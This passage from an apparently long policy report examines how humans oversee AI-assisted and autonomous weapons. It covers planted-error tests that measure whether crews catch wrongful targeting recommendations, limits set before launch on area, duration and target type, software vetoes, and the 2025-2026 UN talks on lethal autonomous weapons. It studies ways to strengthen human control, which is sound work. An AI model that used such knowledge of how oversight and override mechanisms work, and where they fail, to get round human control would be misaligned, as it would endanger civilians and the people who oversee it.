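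*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives an example of what such a test can uncover. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Checking only the radiologists' qualifications would not have revealed these drops.

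A military version needs planted errors for each kind of violation, because a crew that spots every red cross may still miss people surrendering. Each case also needs a right answer.

| Violation | Example of a planted error | How testers know the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Protected emblem | A vehicle labelled "military truck" has a red cross on its roof | They put it there |
| Civilian object | A building labelled "barracks" is now a school, as a recent image shows | They choose a site with a documented history |
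| Surrender | A fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands after the operator approves the attack | They stage the scene |
| Civilian taking no part in the fighting | A farmer carrying a tool is labelled "armed fighter" | They stage the scene |
| Excessive civilian harm | A crowd gathers beside a minor target | Military lawyers assess the case beforehand |

The last row is the hardest. Fogliato and colleagues faced a similar problem because nobody could be certain what some of their X-rays showed. They counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had identified it, though the radiologists agreed only weakly on the difficult images chosen for the study. Testers could ask several lawyers to assess each planned strike independently and use only the cases on which nearly all agree. This would leave out close calls, so a good score would show only that a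 crew recognises clear violations.

For each type of violation, testers should record the share of planted errors the crew stops, the share of sound recommendations it blocks, and the time from the first visible cue until the stop takes effect. A stop that comes after the override window has closed counts as a miss. The crew should have its normal workload, including radio traffic and other tasks, and should not be told when errors will appear.

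The test can also show why a crew failed. Bahner and colleagues hid the spacecraft's readings until a student clicked on them, so the log recorded which ones each student had checked. Of those who ordered the wrong repair, 80% had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 20% had opened all the readings that proved the advice wrong and followed it anyway. A better display or more time might help the first group, but the second already had the evidence. Testers could add a question after each exercise to separate operators who misjudged the evidence from those who doubted the machine but did not dare to stop it.

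Planting errors in live military operations is more dangerous than projecting fake knives onto airport X-rays, because an operator who approves a planted target could start a real attack. Planted recommendations in a decision-support system therefore need a technical block between approval and the weapon. Air-defence crews should face planted tracks only in a simulator or with the launchers disconnected, because otherwise they might dismiss a real missile as another test.

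### How many errors to plant

A perfect score on a short test proves less than it seems to. Suppose a crew stops all 60 planted errors. If its true miss rate is m, and each case is independent, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − m)^60

A crew that misses 4.9% of wrongful attacks, or nearly one in 20, still has a 5% chance of a perfect score. So at 95% confidence, a perfect score rules out miss rates above about 5%, but not rates just below that.

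| Planted errors, all stopped | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If the crew misses three of the 60, its measured miss rate is 5%, but its true rate could be as high as about 12%.

The first row matters because 60 errors divided among five kinds of violation leave 12 of each. A crew could stop all 12 attacks on surrendering fighters in the test and still miss more than one in five in the field. To lower the upper limit on the miss rate to about 5% for every kind of violation, testers need 60 errors of each kind, or 300 in total. The errors must also be different cases, because showing the same school from 60 angles would mostly test whether the crew recognises that school.

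A realistic test takes a long time because errors are rare. If testers plant errors in 2% of recommendations and the crew handles one recommendation every two minutes, it takes 3,000 recommendations and 100 hours to present 60 errors. Testing all five violations with 60 errors each takes 500 hours. Raising the share of errors to 20% cuts the total to 50 hours, but the crew then meets an error every ten minutes on average and soon learns to expect them.

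Pooling results across crews shortens the test for each crew. Thirty crews that each face ten planted errors produce 300 cases. But the pooled miss rate is an average, so it can hide a bad crew. If one crew misses five of its ten errors and the other 29 miss none, the pooled rate is only 1.7%.

### How a test can flatter a crew

The surprise of a machine's failure wears off quickly. In the spacecraft experiment, 80% of the students who had never seen the aid fail missed its first silent failure, but only 22% missed the second. Averaging the two would give a miss rate of about 51%, far below the rate for an operator who meets a machine's first error after months of reliable service. Testers should therefore report each operator's first planted error separately. Testing 60 operators with one planted error each may also give a better picture of a force than testing one operator with 60.

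Planted errors can also improve the performance they are supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues found that inserting known targets into visual searches makes people less likely to miss rare ones. This is a good reason to plant errors permanently, as airports do. A force that tests its crews for a month and then stops should expect their performance to decline again.

Planted errors may be too easy to spot. Testers can include only mistakes they have thought of, and an image edited by hand may look slightly wrong in a way that a real error does not. Records of actual failures are a better source of test cases. A test for Patriot crews could include a friendly aircraft descending with a broken IFF, and ghost tracks from neighbouring radars. Crews also talk to one another, so testers need new cases regularly.

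Operators may find it easier to object in a test because nobody dies if they are wrong. A more realistic exercise would have a superior press them for the next target and require them to file the usual report on each attack they stop. The test also needs to limit how many legitimate attacks operators can block and still pass, or they could pass by stopping nearly everything.

The military experiments described earlier differed from this kind of test because the cadets, at West Point and in Australia, knew they were in a study, and their machines were wrong about half the time. A test of working crews would need a realistic error rate and their own equipment. A force could publish the totals without revealing how its weapons work.

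Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for people who use automated systems. Such a standard could include a planted-error test. For example, a crew might have to stop at least 57 of 60 planted errors in time while blocking no more than 5% of sound attacks. The result would apply only to the software and conditions tested. A software update may remove errors the crew has learned to catch and introduce others, so the crew would have to retake the test.

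## Setting limits before launch instead of relying on an override

Even a crew that passes a planted-error test will miss some wrongful attacks. A force can prevent many of these without the crew's help by setting limits on the weapon before launch. Commanders can limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They can also allow the weapon to operate only where there are no civilians, and have it shut down automatically if conditions change. Limits built into the weapon keep working when the radio link fails or the operator is looking elsewhere.

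### An anti-missile gun on the open sea

Imagine a warship with a gun that may fire without approval, but only at incoming missiles. The settings below are illustrative.

| Limit | Setting | Wrongful attacks it prevents | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Objects flying faster than 200 metres a second on course to hit the ship | Attacks on fishing boats, helicopters and people in the water | A friendly jet diving towards the ship |
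| Area | Within 5 km of the ship | Attacks on distant ships and on airliners at cruising height | Rounds that miss and land farther away |
| Duration | 30 minutes, unless the crew renews it | Attacks after the threat has passed | Any mistake within the 30 minutes |
| Number of engagements | Four | A fault that makes the gun fire at one friendly aircraft after another | The first four mistakes |
| Absence of civilians | No civilian ship or aircraft within 20 km at activation | Civilian deaths from stray rounds or debris | A boat that the radar missed or that arrives later |
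| Automatic shutdown | The gun stops if its radar fails or it receives a civilian transponder signal | Firing on faulty data or at an identifiable airliner | An airliner with a broken transponder |

The gun cannot fire at slow radar tracks, so nobody has to notice that one of them is a fishing boat. In the earlier example of a crew that stops 32% of wrongful decisions, about 14 of 20 wrongful attacks go ahead. If limits rule out 18 of the 20, two go ahead even when nobody is watching. Without the limits, the crew would have to stop 90% of wrongful decisions to get the same result.

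The limits also prevent the gun from engaging some legitimate targets, such as a slow attack drone or a boat full of explosives. The ship needs another weapon for those, perhaps one that fires only when a person approves. A fifth missile would get past the gun unless the crew renewed its permission in time.

The two remaining wrongful attacks are probably the hardest for a crew to catch, because anything that passes all six limits looks much like a missile, as the returning F/A-18s did to the crew of the Gettysburg. A limit on target types also depends on how the software recognises each type. Narrower criteria might have kept Patriot from shooting down the Tornado in 2003, but they could also have let an unfamiliar missile through.

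### When the conditions change after launch

A clock can enforce a time limit and a counter can enforce a limit on engagements. The absence of civilians is harder to guarantee, because somebody has to check for them and the answer can change. If civilian vessels arrive at random, one every ten hours on average, then

P(at least one arrives within t hours) = 1 − e^(−t/10)

The chance that a civilian enters the area after the check is about 5% in half an hour, 45% in six hours and 91% in a day, so a short time limit makes the check much more reliable. In a city, where people come and go every few seconds, no practical time limit would be short enough. A commander who wanted to use the weapon there would have to drop the condition that no civilians are present.

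Limits set before launch cannot correct false information. A Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates is tightly restricted, since it flies to one place and explodes once. At Minab, the coordinates came from old data and were those of a school. Limits also do not help if the commander intends an unlawful attack. If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia attack is right, Russian forces restricted the drone to a small area and a type of target, but they chose a petrol station.

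### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes making some of these limits compulsory. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow states to use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

The second restriction deals with targets whose status can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. An operator would have to discover the change and stop the attack in time, whereas a weapon restricted to attacking tanks should not strike the bus. Targets such as missiles and warships are much less likely to become civilian objects while the weapon is on its way.

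The same difficulty underlies the argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. It also expects the weapons to spread beyond war. Armed groups could acquire or modify them, and police could use them even though human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch supports a ban on targeting people and calls for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control.

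These rules would remove most of the judgements that depend on a person's gestures or intentions, but a tank crew may be climbing out to surrender when the weapon arrives. Somebody also has to weigh the expected civilian harm, because a tank may be parked beside a crowded clinic.

The main drawback is that the rules would forbid some lawful attacks. Many of the Russian trucks that Ukrainian drones target may be military objectives only because of how Russian forces use them. If the same is true of a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade, a strict reading would stop a force from using an autonomous weapon to defend itself against that drone. A treaty could make an exception for incoming drones, but an exception for trucks would bring back the problem of the bus.

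### The American standard of "appropriate" judgement

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, is more flexible. Its 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack.

The directive also requires tests to show that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask the operator for input. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment.

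The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system does not require an override. As Heller quotes it in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the definition "includes, but is not limited to" weapons that operators can override. A drone that flies beyond radio range could therefore satisfy the directive if its commander exercised enough judgement beforehand.

This flexibility makes sense because different weapons need different kinds of control. A person can examine a building for hours before a planned strike but cannot approve every shot against 30 incoming missiles. But an inspector has little to measure when the standard is "appropriate" judgement. One commander could limit a drone to an area of 1 square kilometre, another could allow the same drone 1,000 square kilometres, and both could say they had exercised appropriate judgement.

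### The case for a legal minimum of human involvement

Supporters of a legal minimum want to keep a person involved because designers cannot foresee every failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, contrasts newer AI systems with Phalanx (a ship's anti-missile gun), Aegis and Patriot. Those older systems follow rules written by engineers, who can trace why an input produced a given output. Newer systems learn from data, and their accuracy can drop without warning in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany.

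A person may recognise a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. In 1999, the NATO pilot steered his weapon away from a church after launch because he saw something he had not expected. But he had a clear view, a working link and enough time, and an operator without these could not have done the same.

ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react immediately. ARI argues that without at least a few seconds to process what is happening, an operator can end up approving attacks without evaluating them.

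Five seconds is unlikely to be enough to catch an unforeseen error. The West Point cadets had longer than that just to identify a picture of an aircraft, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had far longer. ARI's own paper weakens the case further by concluding that operators cannot consistently identify these failures in real time.

The rule could still be useful as a default. A force would normally need a person's decision before each attack, and somebody would have to justify every exception. But the law would have to specify that the weapon holds fire if the operator does nothing. Otherwise a force could comply by giving the operator five seconds to object before the weapon fires, which is hardly different from the present on-the-loop arrangement.

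ARI's other proposal may do more to prevent errors. It would require suppliers to document a system's training data, known failures and appropriate uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. A commander who learns from this record that engineers never tested the software on snow-covered vehicles can forbid its use in winter. The operator then doesn't have to catch the software mistaking a snow-covered ambulance for a military truck.

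Fixed limits are especially useful when software is hard to predict. Even if nobody knows how a trained model will label a combine harvester, a timer can still end the weapon's mission after 30 minutes. ARI acknowledges that the military case for autonomy is strongest when an attack must continue after jamming cuts the link, and that nobody can then recall the weapon. The limits set before launch are then the only human control left, so this is when a commander has the most reason to make them strict.

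### Heller's objection to the idealised human

Critics of autonomous weapons often want a person to decide on each attack. Heller quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, who held that a human should "decide afresh" each time. Heller replies that the weapon makes no decisions and only follows rules people gave it before activation, so the people who chose which kinds of target it would attack have already decided to kill.

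This reply is persuasive for the anti-missile gun, because a commander who has decided to shoot down missiles heading for the ship would learn little about any particular missile that could change that decision. It is less persuasive for attacks on people. The soldiers on the Afghan mountaintop could have agreed beforehand to shoot anyone scouting for the enemy and still have changed their minds when they saw that the scout was a small girl.

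Heller also argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on sound conclusions. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and prone to bias. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually comply with the law better than human soldiers ever have.

The experiments and accidents described earlier show that people miss errors and follow bad advice, which supports his criticism of the idealised human. They do not support the prediction that a machine would break the law less often in the same situations. To test that, researchers would have to give people and machines the same scenes, including people surrendering and buildings that have changed use, and count the unlawful attacks and the lawful ones that were wrongly blocked.

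Heller would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", which emphasises human approval of the weapon before its use. The people who certify weapons have biases too. Before 2003, for example, the Army left a fault in Patriot uncorrected although tests had revealed it. But certifiers have months to repeat a test and are not under fire. Certification can also be combined with supervision, since an operator can watch for problems that the tests missed.

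### Arkin's software veto

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed moving part of the override into the weapon. His "ethical governor" is software that checks each attack the system proposes, before the weapon carries it out, against stored rules based on the laws of war and the force's rules of engagement. The weapon may fire only if its orders call for the attack and no rule forbids it. The governor also searches for a weapon and an aiming point that would cause less civilian harm, and blocks the attack if the expected harm remains too high.

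Arkin argues that an autonomous weapon with built-in limits could behave more ethically than soldiers do. It would feel no anger or fear, and it could hold fire even at the risk of its own destruction. It could also avoid the human tendency to fit new evidence to existing expectations, which he and others see in the shooting down of Iran Air 655. A built-in veto acting at machine speed could also prevent wrongful shots that a human supervisor would be too late to stop.

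The governor can apply its rules only to the data it receives. If the sensors classify an airliner as a missile, the governor will not apply the rule against attacking airliners. A governor that used the Vincennes' correct altitude data might have prevented that attack, but one that relied on Patriot's classification of the Tornado would have allowed the shot.

Proportionality is a further problem because a person has to give the software a figure for the military advantage or a limit on civilian deaths. A governor set to accept 15 civilian deaths for a junior militant would enforce that limit whether or not it was proportionate.

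A faulty veto by the governor can block a proper attack, but it cannot start a wrongful one by itself. The governor might still cause harm indirectly if operators assumed it would catch every violation and stopped checking for violations themselves. Testers would therefore have to measure how well the crew and the governor perform together, including when the governor wrongly lets an attack through.

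### What the UN drafts say about operators

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) drafted elements of a possible agreement.

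The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* combines limits set beforehand with the ability to intervene. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.

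The draft's provision on intervention called for weapons that somebody can deactivate in time "and/or" that can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "or", a drone with no radio link could meet this provision with a timer that destroyed it after an hour, even though nobody could stop a wrongful attack during that hour.

The provision on automation bias was a single sentence calling on states "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Other provisions called for understandable interfaces, training and realistic simulations, which might all help. But the draft did not require states to measure how many wrongful decisions their operators catch, so a state could hold a one-hour briefing on automation bias and say it had taken measures.

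A later version of the draft still had provisions on automation bias, which a delegation welcomed, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, shows that the draft also still included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon.

The group adopted its final report a few days later. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. Human Rights Watch does not list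 automation bias or deactivation among the deletions, which suggests, but does not prove, that those provisions survived.

The loss of predictability and reliability matters for limits as well as overrides. A commander who sets an area of 10 square kilometres needs to know whether the weapon will stay inside that area and how it will behave there. The group's chair said that the agreed measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects, which may partly cover predictability and reliability.

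States also understand human control differently. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia accepted the importance of human control but wanted each state to choose its form, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law. Under Russia's approach, one state could require approval for every shot while another required only a commander's approval at launch, and both could claim to keep humans in control.

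### The November 2026 decision

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations on binding rules by September 2026. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 parties, a majority but far short of consensus. ThePrint reported in March that Russia and the United States were among those opposed to new binding instruments, on the grounds that existing law was enough.

On 21 November, the member states agreed to start developing an international instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the decision uses "elaboration" instead. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the lack of formal negotiations to Russian opposition. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the work should establish which weapons existing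 law forbids and which ones states could regulate.

The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Campaigners called the decision "watered-down" because it sets no clear path to a treaty. Supporters of binding rules can still argue for a treaty during the two years, but the consensus rule lets any member state block it.

A voluntary text would not create a new legal duty to give a weapon a time limit, a restricted area or a working stop control, but it could influence which limits and controls armed forces demand from manufacturers. States would still be bound by existing law, including the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
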